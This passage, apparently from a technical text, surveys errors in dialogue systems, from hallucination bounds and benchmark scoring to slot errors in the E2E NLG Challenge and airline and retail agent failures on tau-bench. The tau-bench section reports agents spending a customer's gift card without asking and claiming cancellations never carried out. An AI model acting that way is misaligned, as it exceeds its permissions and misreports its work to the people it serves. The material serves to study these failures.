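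They begin with *pretraining*, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Their method is to compare generating statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Half of the test items are statements from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from *E*. A language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") for the share of items it misjudges and err for the probability that it generates an error. Then

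$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the judge wrongly accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

The judge can also reject valid statements, because the model gives them too little probability. The quantity δ measures *miscalibration*, the gap between how often training text and the model's own output fall above the 1/|*E*| threshold. If δ is small and valid statements in the training text often fall below the threshold, the model's output must fall below it about as often. There are only |*V*| valid statements, and each one below the threshold has probability at most 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be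 errors. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever there is a gap, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

The bound is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The result builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of things seen only once in it.

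The full theorem is weaker than this for small datasets because it subtracts several corrections. The largest is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is now the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, so the theorem implies with 99% confidence only that a well-calibrated model will err on at least about 8% of such questions. With a hundred million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%.

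Better models can avoid some errors that have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, because the network receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. Writing out steps can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training data, though a model that searches the web may find it.

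The proof does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is more or less a rule-based dialogue system, with the same narrow coverage.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist through the training that follows pretraining partly because of how the field scores its models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small *p* is. A developer who wants a high place on a leaderboard therefore has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

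They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

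This part of the argument has less support than the part about pretraining. The count of benchmarks shows that an incentive exists, but the 2025 paper has no experiment that trains the same model under both kinds of scoring and compares the results. Developers can also reduce hallucination while those benchmarks remain in use. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), claims significantly fewer hallucinations for GPT-5, though the company is reporting on its own product.

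Other researchers put less weight on scoring. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, also attributes errors to gaps in knowledge, poor data and the generation process. If so, better scoring would remove only some of the errors. Kalai and colleagues accept much of this. They list errors copied from training text as a separate cause, and they warn that scoring still rewards a model with a search tool for guessing when the search finds nothing.

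*Innovation* (2026) identifies a limitation in an earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds. That proof defines a "fact" as anything that the source documents can contain, so if a model trained on Wikipedia produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, the statement would count as a hallucination. The proof also did not include prompts. The 2025 version adds prompts and lets *E* be any set of plausible errors, which answers most of the objection. It still assumes that the training text has no errors, but real text does contain them, so the bound is probably too low.

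### What an instruction in the prompt can do

The threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose is part of *x* in the formula, as is an airline's ban in the system prompt. Suppose that adding the ban lowers the score of "free" in the table from 3 to −2. At a temperature of 1, the word's probability drops from 67% to 1.3%, but with sampling, about 130 of every 10,000 passengers in this position would still get the forbidden offer. Greedy decoding would prevent it here, because "not" now has the highest score, but a differently worded request would produce different scores. Developers also train models to favour the system prompt over users' messages, which changes the probabilities but does not set any of them to zero.

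Instructions often work well. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test with 50 questions, some of which the models should have declined. With instructions alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no answers they should have withheld, though they declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still had a hallucination rate of 6%. All three models are now dated, and a model with a true error rate of almost 6% could still make no errors on 50 questions.

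Moon's experiment separates the effect of an instruction's wording from the effect of its content. It used open models with 3 to 8 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, Moon then raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have made the models decline more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The mention of abstaining affected the models' behavior far more than the threshold did.

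Without the extra line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the rule. For one model version, up to 40% of questions showed this contradiction. Poor estimates of their own accuracy do not fully explain the models' failure. In a separate test, Moon stated in the prompt how likely a candidate answer was to be right, so the model only had to compare two numbers. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

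Moon also used ordinary code to make the comparison. The code took the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, corrected it using labelled examples, and compared the result with *t*. Raising the threshold could then never lead to more answers, but the quality of the decisions depended on the correction. When Moon fitted the correction to one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the code scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the prompt with the extra line.

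Larger models do better, but not well enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon, the four leading models in the paper's case study abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than a model that declined every question.

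### Which outputs a user can reach

Cheng and colleagues ask whether any sequence of prompts can produce a given kind of output. They treat a conversation as a control process. The designer picks a property to measure, such as reply length. The *reachable set* from a given opening contains every value that some sequence of user messages can produce by a given turn. A system is *controllable* on a set of values if users can reach all of them from every opening. Because a single opening can make a system fail this test, they also define an *α-controllable set*, whose values users can reach from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings.

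In their example, a conversation can start in four ways, and the user then asks for a sentence of 1 to 10 words. Suppose users can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four openings, and every other length from at most two. With α = 0.25, the controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}.

A model that wrote eight words when asked for two, and two when asked for eight, could reach both lengths, but a designer usually needs a model that writes the length requested. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately measure *calibration*, which is how closely the output follows the request.

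For their main experiment, the researchers asked three small models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and scored the result with another neural network. If the score was off, they told the model in the next user message that its story was too formal or too informal, and gave both the target and the score. They had checked by hand that some prompt could produce stories at both extremes. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended to write formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole range, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot the target.

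They then compared Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this time without examples. The share of the formality range that users could reach kept increasing up to the largest model. Calibration improved quickly among the smallest models but levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the paper gives both figures). Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for a system that picked a formality at random.

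Formality may be unusually hard to request as a number, since Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for even or odd numbers or for strings of a given length. Sampling and greedy decoding gave broadly the same results, so random token choice does not seem to be the main cause of the failures. The experiments don't cover the largest current models, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not carry over to other sets of prompts or other measures.

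### ELIZA inside a neural network

*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) used ELIZA to test whether a neural network can represent exact rules. The *Transformer*, the type of network behind most LLMs, processes text in layers. In each layer, *attention heads* let the calculation at one position use information from earlier positions.

Friedman and colleagues worked out on paper how a Transformer could run ELIZA. For the pattern `0 YOU 0 ME`, each layer checks a slightly longer beginning of the pattern, first any words, then "you", and so on. The network does this for every pattern at once, takes the highest-ranked match, finds the next template in that pattern's cycle and copies the user's words into it. The design reproduces ELIZA's main rules, including the memory queue, but the maximum number and length of messages must be fixed in advance.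 The Transformer architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from following rules exactly.

Training gave a less exact result. The researchers trained eight-layer Transformers on 100,000 artificial conversations in which random letters replaced words. The networks soon picked the right template almost every time, except when no pattern matched. They made more mistakes in carrying out the rule, and these increased with the length of the passage they had to copy. They also had trouble after several sentences had entered and left the memory queue.

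The copying errors probably occur because the network matches letters instead of counting positions. Counting positions always works. To match letters, the network takes the last few letters it has produced, finds them in the user's message and copies the letter that comes next. This can fail when the message repeats itself. Suppose the network matches two letters at a time and the message is "c d e c d f". After producing "c d e c d", it finds "c d" twice in the message and may copy "e" again instead of "f". Networks trained on text with little repetition did well on similar text and very badly on repetitive text, which suggests that they had learned to match letters.

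The networks also used their own earlier replies to work out their place in the cycle of templates, whereas ELIZA keeps a record of the templates it has used, separate from the transcript. When the researchers replaced one of a network's earlier replies with a different template, its next choice almost always followed on from the false reply. A mistake in one turn could therefore cause another later.

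The obstacle for these small networks was what they learned from training. Friedman and colleagues did not test whether deployed chatbots use the same methods, and today's models are far larger and train on far more text. Their work does show how indirect a developer's control over a neural model is. A programmer can write code that makes ELIZA copy by position, whereas Friedman and colleagues could only vary the amount of repetition in the training data and then test what the networks had learned. They found that a moderate amount of repetition worked best.

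## Wrong facts in single task-based replies

A neural system's task is easiest when it already has the right facts, in the form of a meaning representation, and only has to put them into words. Mistakes in choosing an action, such as changing the wrong booking, happen in other steps, so a false statement in this step comes only from the wording. False statements are also easy to count here, because each reply can be checked against the meaning representation.

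### Four errors and one rate

The E2E NLG Challenge (for "end-to-end natural language generation") was a large competition in this task, which Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, describe in detail. Each system had to describe places to eat and drink from lists of slots. One test input had three slots: the name (Cotto), the type of venue (coffee shop) and the location (near The Bakers). Four of the replies were:

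| System | Reply | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TR2 (templates) | "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers." | none |
| TGen (neural) | "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range", then the correct location | added price |
| Gong (neural) | "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." | missing venue type |
| Sheff2 (neural) | "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." | wrong venue type |

TGen's addition might be true of Cotto, but nothing in the input supports it. The remaining kind of error is repetition. *Learning from Mistakes* (Reed, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a reply twice places a coffee shop in Midtown West and twice praises its decor. The reply also leaves out the shop's customer rating of 1 out of 5.

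The *slot error rate* combines all four:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{missing} + \text{added} + \text{wrong} + \text{repeated}}{\text{slots to be expressed}}.$$

Each faulty reply about Cotto has one error in three slots, an error rate of 33%. The Midtown West reply has two repetitions and one omission in five slots, a rate of 60%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on how many slots a system can add or repeat. Reed and colleagues give an example that scored 117%.

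This formula counts all errors equally, although some matter much more to a customer than others. Gong's reply is vague, while Sheff2's could send someone who wants coffee to a pub. One crowd worker who scored the Cotto replies gave 100 to TR2's, 85 to both TGen's and Gong's, and 82 to Sheff2's. The same worker took three points off another correct reply, apparently because it had no full stop.

Studies also define the rate in slightly different ways, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, leave repetitions out. The challenge report divides all errors by all slots in the test, whereas Reed and colleagues calculate a rate for each reply and average them. If a two-slot reply contains one error and an eight-slot reply contains none, the first method gives 10% and the second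 gives 25%.

The error rate per reply can also be high even when the rate per slot is low. The challenge's test inputs had nearly seven slots on average. If a system gets 4% of slots wrong and the errors are independent, about a quarter of its replies will contain at least one error.

### The E2E NLG Challenge

The organisers received 62 systems from 17 institutions. Their dataset paired meaning representations with descriptions by crowd workers. It had 51,426 pairs, 42,061 of them for training. The 630 test inputs were combinations of slots and values that did not occur in training, and they averaged 6.9 slots, compared with 5.5 in the training data.

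The teams picked 20 main systems in total, one or two each, and the organisers added their own neural system, TGen, as a baseline. Twelve of the 20 were *sequence-to-sequence* networks, which read the slots as a sequence and write the reply token by token. Five used templates or handwritten rules, and three learned from the data in other ways.

Crowd workers ranked the replies in two separate tasks. They judged *naturalness* from the sentences alone, by whether a native speaker could have produced them. They judged *quality* with the meaning representation also in view, so wrong or missing facts could lower the ranking. An algorithm turned these comparisons into an overall order. The table gives the range of ranks, out of 21, in which each system fell at least 95% of the time when the organisers repeated the calculation. A "complete" reply has nothing missing or added.

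| System | Method | Naturalness | Quality | Complete (people) | Complete (script) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | neural | 2–3 | 1 | 74% | 91% |
| TUDA | handwritten templates | 5–10 | 2–4 | 74% | 100% |
| Gong | neural | 9–12 | 2–5 | 74% | 92% |
| TGen | neural | 4–8 | 3–6 | 69% | 79% |
| TR2 | templates mined from data | 20–21 | 15–16 | 73% | 66% |
| FORGe3 | templates mined from data | 20–21 | 15–16 | 60% | 41% |
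| Chen | neural | 2–4 | 20–21 | 27% | 11% |
| Sheff2 | neural | 1 | 20–21 | 26% | 5% |

Sheff2 ranked first for naturalness but was in the bottom group for quality. Its replies averaged 17 tokens, against 24 for the human descriptions of the same inputs. A judge who sees only a short, plain sentence can't tell that half the facts are missing. Sheff2 is a good example of fluency without correctness, which a test of naturalness alone would have missed.

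TUDA shows almost the opposite pattern. Its developers wrote a small set of templates by hand, and judges found the results somewhat less natural but ranked them near the top for quality. But templates could still produce inaccurate replies. TR2 and FORGe3 took their templates from the training data by replacing the values in human-written sentences with gaps. If a crowd worker had forgotten to mention the price, a template made from that sentence would omit it every time. The organisers suspect that this explains FORGe3's low completeness.

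Slug, a neural system, was declared the overall winner. It ranked first for quality, clearly ahead of every other entrant, and second or third for naturalness. So a neural generator could satisfy both groups of judges, though Slug was much more elaborate than a plain network. It combined three networks to read the input and compared its candidate replies with the required slots before choosing one.

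BLEU, an automatic score that measures word overlap, ranked Chen above TUDA, even though the script counted 11% of Chen's replies as complete and 100% of TUDA's. Across all systems, Dušek and colleagues found weak correlations, below 0.2, between such scores and human judgements, which fits Vázquez and Torres's results for GPT-2.

### Why people and the script disagreed

For the human count, crowd workers marked missing and added information in each reply, and nobody checked their answers. The script searched each reply for phrases that can express a slot's value. For the area "riverside", it has to accept "near the river" as well as "riverside". The organisers had extended an earlier script after looking at 500 examples from the dataset, but no list of phrases covers every correct wording.

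The systems rank in a broadly similar order under both methods, but the percentages differ widely. Four systems tied for first at 74% in the human count, while the same four scored between 88% and 100% with the script. The workers' own mistakes may well have kept any system from scoring higher, which would explain the tie. The workers also reported added information in 19% of TUDA's replies, more than for any other system, even though TUDA can only fill in a few fixed sentences.

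TUDA got a perfect score from the script, probably because the script's patterns covered all of TUDA's templates. It used only 57 different tokens (words and punctuation marks, with restaurant names removed) across the whole test. The score may be accurate, but the script had more chances to make mistakes on systems with more varied wording. TR2 used 399 different tokens, and people rated 73% of its replies as complete, while the script rated 66% as complete.

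Sheff2 used only 59 different tokens, so varied wording can't explain the gap between its scores of 26% and 5%. It is more likely that the workers overlooked omissions. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser offer some support for trusting the script on neural output. They checked a similar script by hand on 400 replies from TGen and found that it had misjudged only two. It made at least one mistake in 39 of 200 human descriptions, which vary more.

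### Where the errors came from

Most of the errors in both studies were omissions, and in the restaurant task the networks left facts out far more often than they invented them. Public discussion of neural text, by contrast, usually focuses on invented facts, as do researchers who study image captioning, sports reports and machine translation.

Errors in the training data were one cause. The organisers paid workers two cents a description and did not penalise them for skipping a slot. In a sample of 50 pairs, 11 descriptions lacked something in the meaning representation and 9 contained something extra, so 40% were faulty. For about a fifth of the dataset, workers saw pictures instead of a written list. Pictures produced more natural sentences, but workers often left out what was hard to draw, such as the fact that the place was a restaurant.

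Cotto also appears in the training data, with a different, seven-slot input that places it by the river. One worker wrote that it was in the city centre and left out the price. Another called it cheap and gave it one star, but didn't mention its location or type of food. A network trained on such pairs learns that a description may omit or change what the input contains.

Dušek and colleagues tested this cause by cleaning the data. They used a script to identify which slots each human-written sentence expressed, then replaced the original meaning representation with a matching one, leaving the sentences unchanged. They then retrained TGen without any check on its output. On the original test inputs, its slot error rate fell from 15.94% to 0.97%. Correcting only the omissions reduced it to 2.61%, while correcting only the additions left it at 13.09%.

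The same script cleaned the data and scored the replies, so any error it can't detect would survive the cleaning and go uncounted. The researchers therefore also read 100 replies for each training set, from TGen with its usual output check. They found 22 missing slots after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data. Minor fluency errors fell from 14 to 5. Noisy data seems to have caused most of TGen's errors.

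Another cause is the way a network chooses sentences. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token makes it smaller. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 12-token reply has a probability of 28% and a 20-token reply only 12%. A search for the most probable reply therefore tends to favour short, common phrasing. The network also assigns a probability to ending the reply at each point. A network trained only on complete descriptions would rarely end a reply early, but crowd workers often ended their descriptions early, so the network learned that this was likely.

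Finally, an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network has no component that tracks which slots it has already expressed. Its attention mechanism gives it access to the input while it generates a reply, but training does not force it to use each slot exactly once. The five systems ranked lowest for quality were all sequence-to-sequence networks that chose their replies without an explicit check of slot coverage. Every sequence-to-sequence network that ranked higher had such a check. The systems also differed in many other ways, so this pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one system only by adding a check.

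### Gates

The oldest protection is the placeholder method described earlier. The code that fills in the values can also count the placeholders to detect a missing or repeated slot. But placeholders do not work for values that have no fixed wording. For example, if a restaurant does not admit children, the reply might say "adults only" or "no kids".

A *gate* tracks what the network still has to express. *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) uses a gate set by hand. Once a slot's placeholder appeared in the reply, the program reduced that slot's influence on later tokens, and removing that influence immediately worked best. This rule only works for slots that have placeholders, so the group replaced it with a learned one in another paper.

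In that version, which Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, present, a list *d* holds a number for each slot. For Cotto it would start as (1, 1, 1), for the name, venue type and location. (The real list also records the purpose of the reply.) At each token, the network computes a list *r* of numbers between 0 and 1 and updates *d*:

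$$d_t = r_t \odot d_{t-1},$$

where ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. After the network writes the name, the first entry of *r* should be close to 0, which changes *d* to roughly (0, 1, 1). After "coffee shop", *d* should be about (0, 0, 1). The choice of the next token depends on *d*, so the location becomes more likely and a second mention of the name less likely. No entry of *r* exceeds 1, which means that a slot stays off once it is off.

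Training penalises the network for leaving anything in *d* at the end of the sentence, which suggests that the sentence has omitted something. It also penalises switching off several slots at one token. These penalties don't guarantee a correct sentence, because the network learns from examples which words express a slot and can learn this badly.

The gate had mixed results on the challenge data. In the cleaning experiment, a network with this kind of gate had a slot error rate of 31.51%, and clean data reduced it only to 29.37%. Dušek and colleagues suspect that the network needs placeholders for more values than their version of the data provided. But ZHAW2, a challenge entry with the same kind of gate, produced complete replies 76% of the time, as measured by the script, so implementation details probably matter a great deal.

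### Reranking

*Reranking* leaves the network as it is and checks its output. The network first generates several candidate replies. A classifier, usually another small network, then reads each candidate and reports which slots it expresses. The program compares this report with the meaning representation and picks the candidate with the best score, which in simplified form is

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \lambda E(y),$$

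where *E* is the number of slot errors and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a network gives "Cotto is a place near The Bakers" a probability of 20% and the complete sentence 3%. Their logarithms are about −1.6 and −3.5, so without a check the program would choose the vague sentence. With λ = 100, the value that Wen and colleagues used, the missing venue type lowers the vague sentence's score to −101.6, so the program sends the complete sentence. With such a large penalty, the program uses probability only to choose between candidates that have equally few errors.

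Wen and colleagues' first system combined the hand-set gate with reranking. On 1,039 test inputs with 1,848 slots, it made no slot errors, matching a handcrafted generator that had been tuned over a long period. Human judges preferred the neural replies in 55% of comparisons, and in 63% when the system varied its wording by choosing at random among its five best candidates.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because the program selected its replies using the same error count that the researchers used to score them. It means that at least one of the 20 candidates was always free of errors that the count could detect. The count also relied on matching placeholders, so it probably missed mistakes about whether a restaurant admits children. Still, an older statistical method that chose from the same number of candidates by the same count made about 48 errors, so the neural network must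 have produced better candidates.

A reranker can fail because the network never produced a correct candidate or because the classifier chose badly. The cleaning experiment helps to separate these. Besides TGen's normal classifier, the researchers tried using the scoring script itself to choose the reply, which gives the lowest error rate that any choice among the candidates could achieve:

| Training data | No check | Classifier | Scoring script |
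|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% | 1.80% |
| Cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

With the original data, the classifier removed almost three-quarters of the errors. More than half of the remaining errors occurred when the classifier failed to choose a better candidate that was available, possibly because it had learned from the same noisy pairs as the network. Training on clean data without any check also produced fewer errors than training on noisy data and always choosing the best candidate. For a team with a limited budget, correcting the training pairs would have been the better first step.

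These gains came with little loss of fluency, but variety is harder to combine with accuracy. Slug's developers also entered a version trained only on complex sentences. It wrote more varied descriptions, but its completeness, as measured by the script, dropped from 91% to 78%. One of its replies described The Cricketers as "a family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly". TUDA, which used handwritten templates, was accurate but the most repetitive system in the competition, and people who use a dialogue system every day soon get tired of hearing the same sentence. The organisers concluded that rules work quite well in a domain as small as this one. Among the systems that learn from data, they recommended networks with reranking.

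### Constraints and new combinations

*Constrained decoding* acts before reranking, while the network is generating the reply. Grammar constraints can enforce a format but do not determine which facts belong in it. In 2019 work mentioned in the challenge report, Balakrishnan and colleagues tied the constraint to the content. They gave the meaning representation a tree structure and marked which phrase in each training sentence expressed which slot. A network trained on these sentences generates the marks along with the words. Software can then block a mark for a price range that is not in the input, or keep the reply from ending before the venue type is marked. This would prevent TGen's addition and Gong's omission, but not necessarily Sheff2's incorrect "pub", because a phrase can be marked as the venue type and still name the wrong type.

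All these methods depend on the network having learned to express the slots together. Reed and colleagues tested what happens when each slot is familiar but the combination is new. They trained a network on two restaurant datasets, one with slots for decor and service and the other with slots for customer rating and whether a place suits families. Each of the 3,040 test inputs combined slots found only in one dataset with slots found only in the other. The slot error rate was 45%, and only 3.5% of the replies had no errors. On ordinary test inputs from each dataset, the same network had slot error rates of 18% and 6%.

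A business will sooner or later add a field to its database. With a template system, someone then has to write a new sentence or clause for the field. A neural network may need new training examples that combine the field with the old ones, and the developer can't tell from its fluent output that these examples are missing.

Reed and colleagues turned the network's mistakes into training data. Suppose the input specifies a cheap pub with fantastic food, and the network describes a fast food restaurant with good food. The sentence is wrong for that input but would correctly describe another restaurant. A rule-based program extracted the slots that the sentence did express and paired them with the sentence as a new training example. The researchers could not use replies with repetitions, because no valid meaning representation lists the same slot twice.

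The retraining began with 1,405 such pairs alongside about 77,000 original ones and was repeated for ten rounds. The slot error rate fell to 3%, and 81% of replies to a fresh set of mixed inputs were free of errors. As in the cleaning experiment, the same program did both the labelling and the scoring. Two experts checked 200 replies the network had produced before this retraining and found an average error rate of 46%, compared with the program's 45%.

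### From average accuracy to rare failures, and to LLMs

TGen's best practical result was an error rate of 0.12% of slots, or roughly 8 errors per 1,000 replies of the length tested. A company sending 100,000 such replies a month would send about 800 errors. Reiter, in *Challenges are Same for Neural and Rule NLG*, criticises academic evaluations for reporting average performance when companies need to know about the worst cases. He has built several text generators and considers rules much easier to put into production for this kind of work, but he reports that unusual inputs are among the biggest problems for developers of rule-based systems.

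None of the error rates above comes from an LLM. TGen and Wen and colleagues' networks had layers of only 50 to 80 units and learned to write sentences almost entirely from restaurant descriptions. An LLM can write fluent English before it is given any meaning representations. An operator may be able to describe the task in a prompt instead of paying for 42,000 descriptions, which would remove the faulty training pairs that caused most of TGen's errors. Current models may well express three slots about a coffee shop almost without error, so they should not be judged by the older error rates.

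The other causes are harder to remove. An LLM also writes token by token, and instructing it to mention every slot makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out. LLMs may also make different kinds of errors. Dušek and colleagues suggest that networks invent facts when they rely too heavily on which words usually go together. An LLM has learned far more of these associations, perhaps including some about real places with the same name as the one in the input. LLMs may therefore be more likely to add an unsupported remark about low prices than to omit the venue type, but confirming this would require counting errors in the output of current models.

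When an LLM writes the replies, developers can still generate several candidates and check their slots, because the check needs only the meaning representation and the finished text. The script that worked on TGen's stock phrases would probably make more mistakes on an LLM's freer wording, as it did on human descriptions. Developers can use another model for the check instead. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), for example, is a metric that uses open-weight LLMs to evaluate generated text and explain the evaluation. Such a model can recognise phrasings that nobody listed, but it is also a neural network and can misread a reply. Developers can also have the LLM help write the rules of a conventional generator instead of the replies themselves, as in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025).

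## Errors across a whole task conversation

A reply generator that receives the right meaning representation can only make mistakes in its wording. To change a flight, a system also has to track what the passenger wants, look up her booking, apply the airline's rules and send a command to the database, often over a dozen or more messages. Small error rates compound across these steps. If a system gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the conversation without a mistake only 82% of the time.

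A pipeline keeps the passenger's wishes in slots, but an LLM agent usually works from one growing text that contains the system prompt with the business rules, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. At each step, the model produces either a message or a command. Ordinary software runs each command and adds the result to the text. Nothing in this process forces the next message to agree with the latest result, or the next command to follow the rules.

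### Four kinds of error

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) sort an agent's errors by which parts of the log are inconsistent with each other. Their examples come from their tests of airline agents.

| Error | What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | actions and business rules | A travel certificate did not work for a refund, so the agent used the customer's gift card without asking. |
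| False statement about the rules | messages and business rules | The agent described a 48-hour free cancellation window that the airline does not offer. |
| False claim about an action | messages and actions | The agent undertook to cancel a booking, the customer confirmed, and the agent never sent the command. |
| Misreported data | messages and lookup results | The agent gave 5 p.m. as the departure time of a flight that leaves at 11 p.m. |

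One conversation can contain several of these errors. The gift card refund and the wrong departure time came from the same conversation, in which the agent booked the right flight. A program that checks commands before they run could have stopped the refund but not the wrong departure time, which appeared only in a message. That error would have left the customer waiting at the airport for six hours.

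### Pipelines and neural systems in 2020

Before LLM agents existed, researchers could compare rules and neural networks by swapping one component of a system at a time. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues built 16 systems this way in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), for tasks such as finding a restaurant and booking a train. A largely handwritten simulated user pursued the same 1,000 goals with each system. A conversation succeeded if, within 20 turns, the system gave all the requested information and offered something that met all the user's conditions.

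| Understanding and state tracking | Dialogue policy | Wording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural understanding, rule-based tracker | rules | human sentences, retrieved | 80.9% |
| the same | learned by reward | human sentences, retrieved | 54.1% |
| the same | rules | neural generator | 43.0% |
| one neural tracker for both (four versions) | rules | human sentences, retrieved | 17.3–27.8% |
| best end-to-end network | (none separate) | (none separate) | 48.5% |

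The best system used a neural network for understanding and rules for decisions. The neural trackers did badly partly because they recorded slot values but not intents, so the policy, the next component, received no signal when a user wanted to confirm a booking time. Testing components separately did not reveal such problems. One tracker was slightly more accurate than another on single turns, but the complete system with the more accurate tracker succeeded less often, at 22.4% against 27.8%.

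The low score for neural wording should be interpreted with some caution. The generator was a version of Wen and colleagues' gated network, and using it increased the average conversation from about 7 turns to 13. The simulated user interpreted each reply with its own network. Retrieved sentences came from the standard collection of dialogues on which the systems were trained, so they may have been unusually easy for that network to interpret. Takanobu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between results from simulated users and results from tests with people.

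None of these systems used an LLM, and the networks learned the tasks from about 10,000 dialogues, so the 32-point gap in 2020 between the best pipeline and the best end-to-end network may not apply to later systems.

### A simulated customer and a database

In τ-bench, an LLM agent cannot see the simulated customer's instructions. In one of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose between the return and the exchange, she prefers the one that saves her more, but she wants to know how much each would save.

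The agent passes if two conditions hold. The final database must be identical to the answer key, which here means that the agent has returned the bottle to the right card and changed nothing else. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is the product

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The conversation can take any route to that result. Yao and colleagues acknowledged the drawback from the start, which is that an agent could return the bottle without asking for confirmation, against the shop's rules, and still score 1.

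The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. They do not calculate how many free bags an airline passenger may take, so the agent has to work that out from her membership level and cabin. The original test had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer can also use tools in these tasks, as in a technical support call where the agent has to guide someone else's actions.

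GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, passed about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 79% of retail tasks and 60% of airline tasks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models to play the customer.

### Pass^k

A company needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time it comes up. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced Pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* attempts. If the agent makes *n* attempts at each of *T* tasks and succeeds $c_t$ times at task *t*, the estimate is

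$$\text{Pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \binom{c_t}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task and *k* is 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups contain only successes. The task therefore contributes 21%, although the agent's success rate is 75%.

A related measure, Pass@k, counts a task as successful if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This suits programmers who can test several versions of some code and keep the one that works, but it is less suitable for airline passengers, who get only one attempt.

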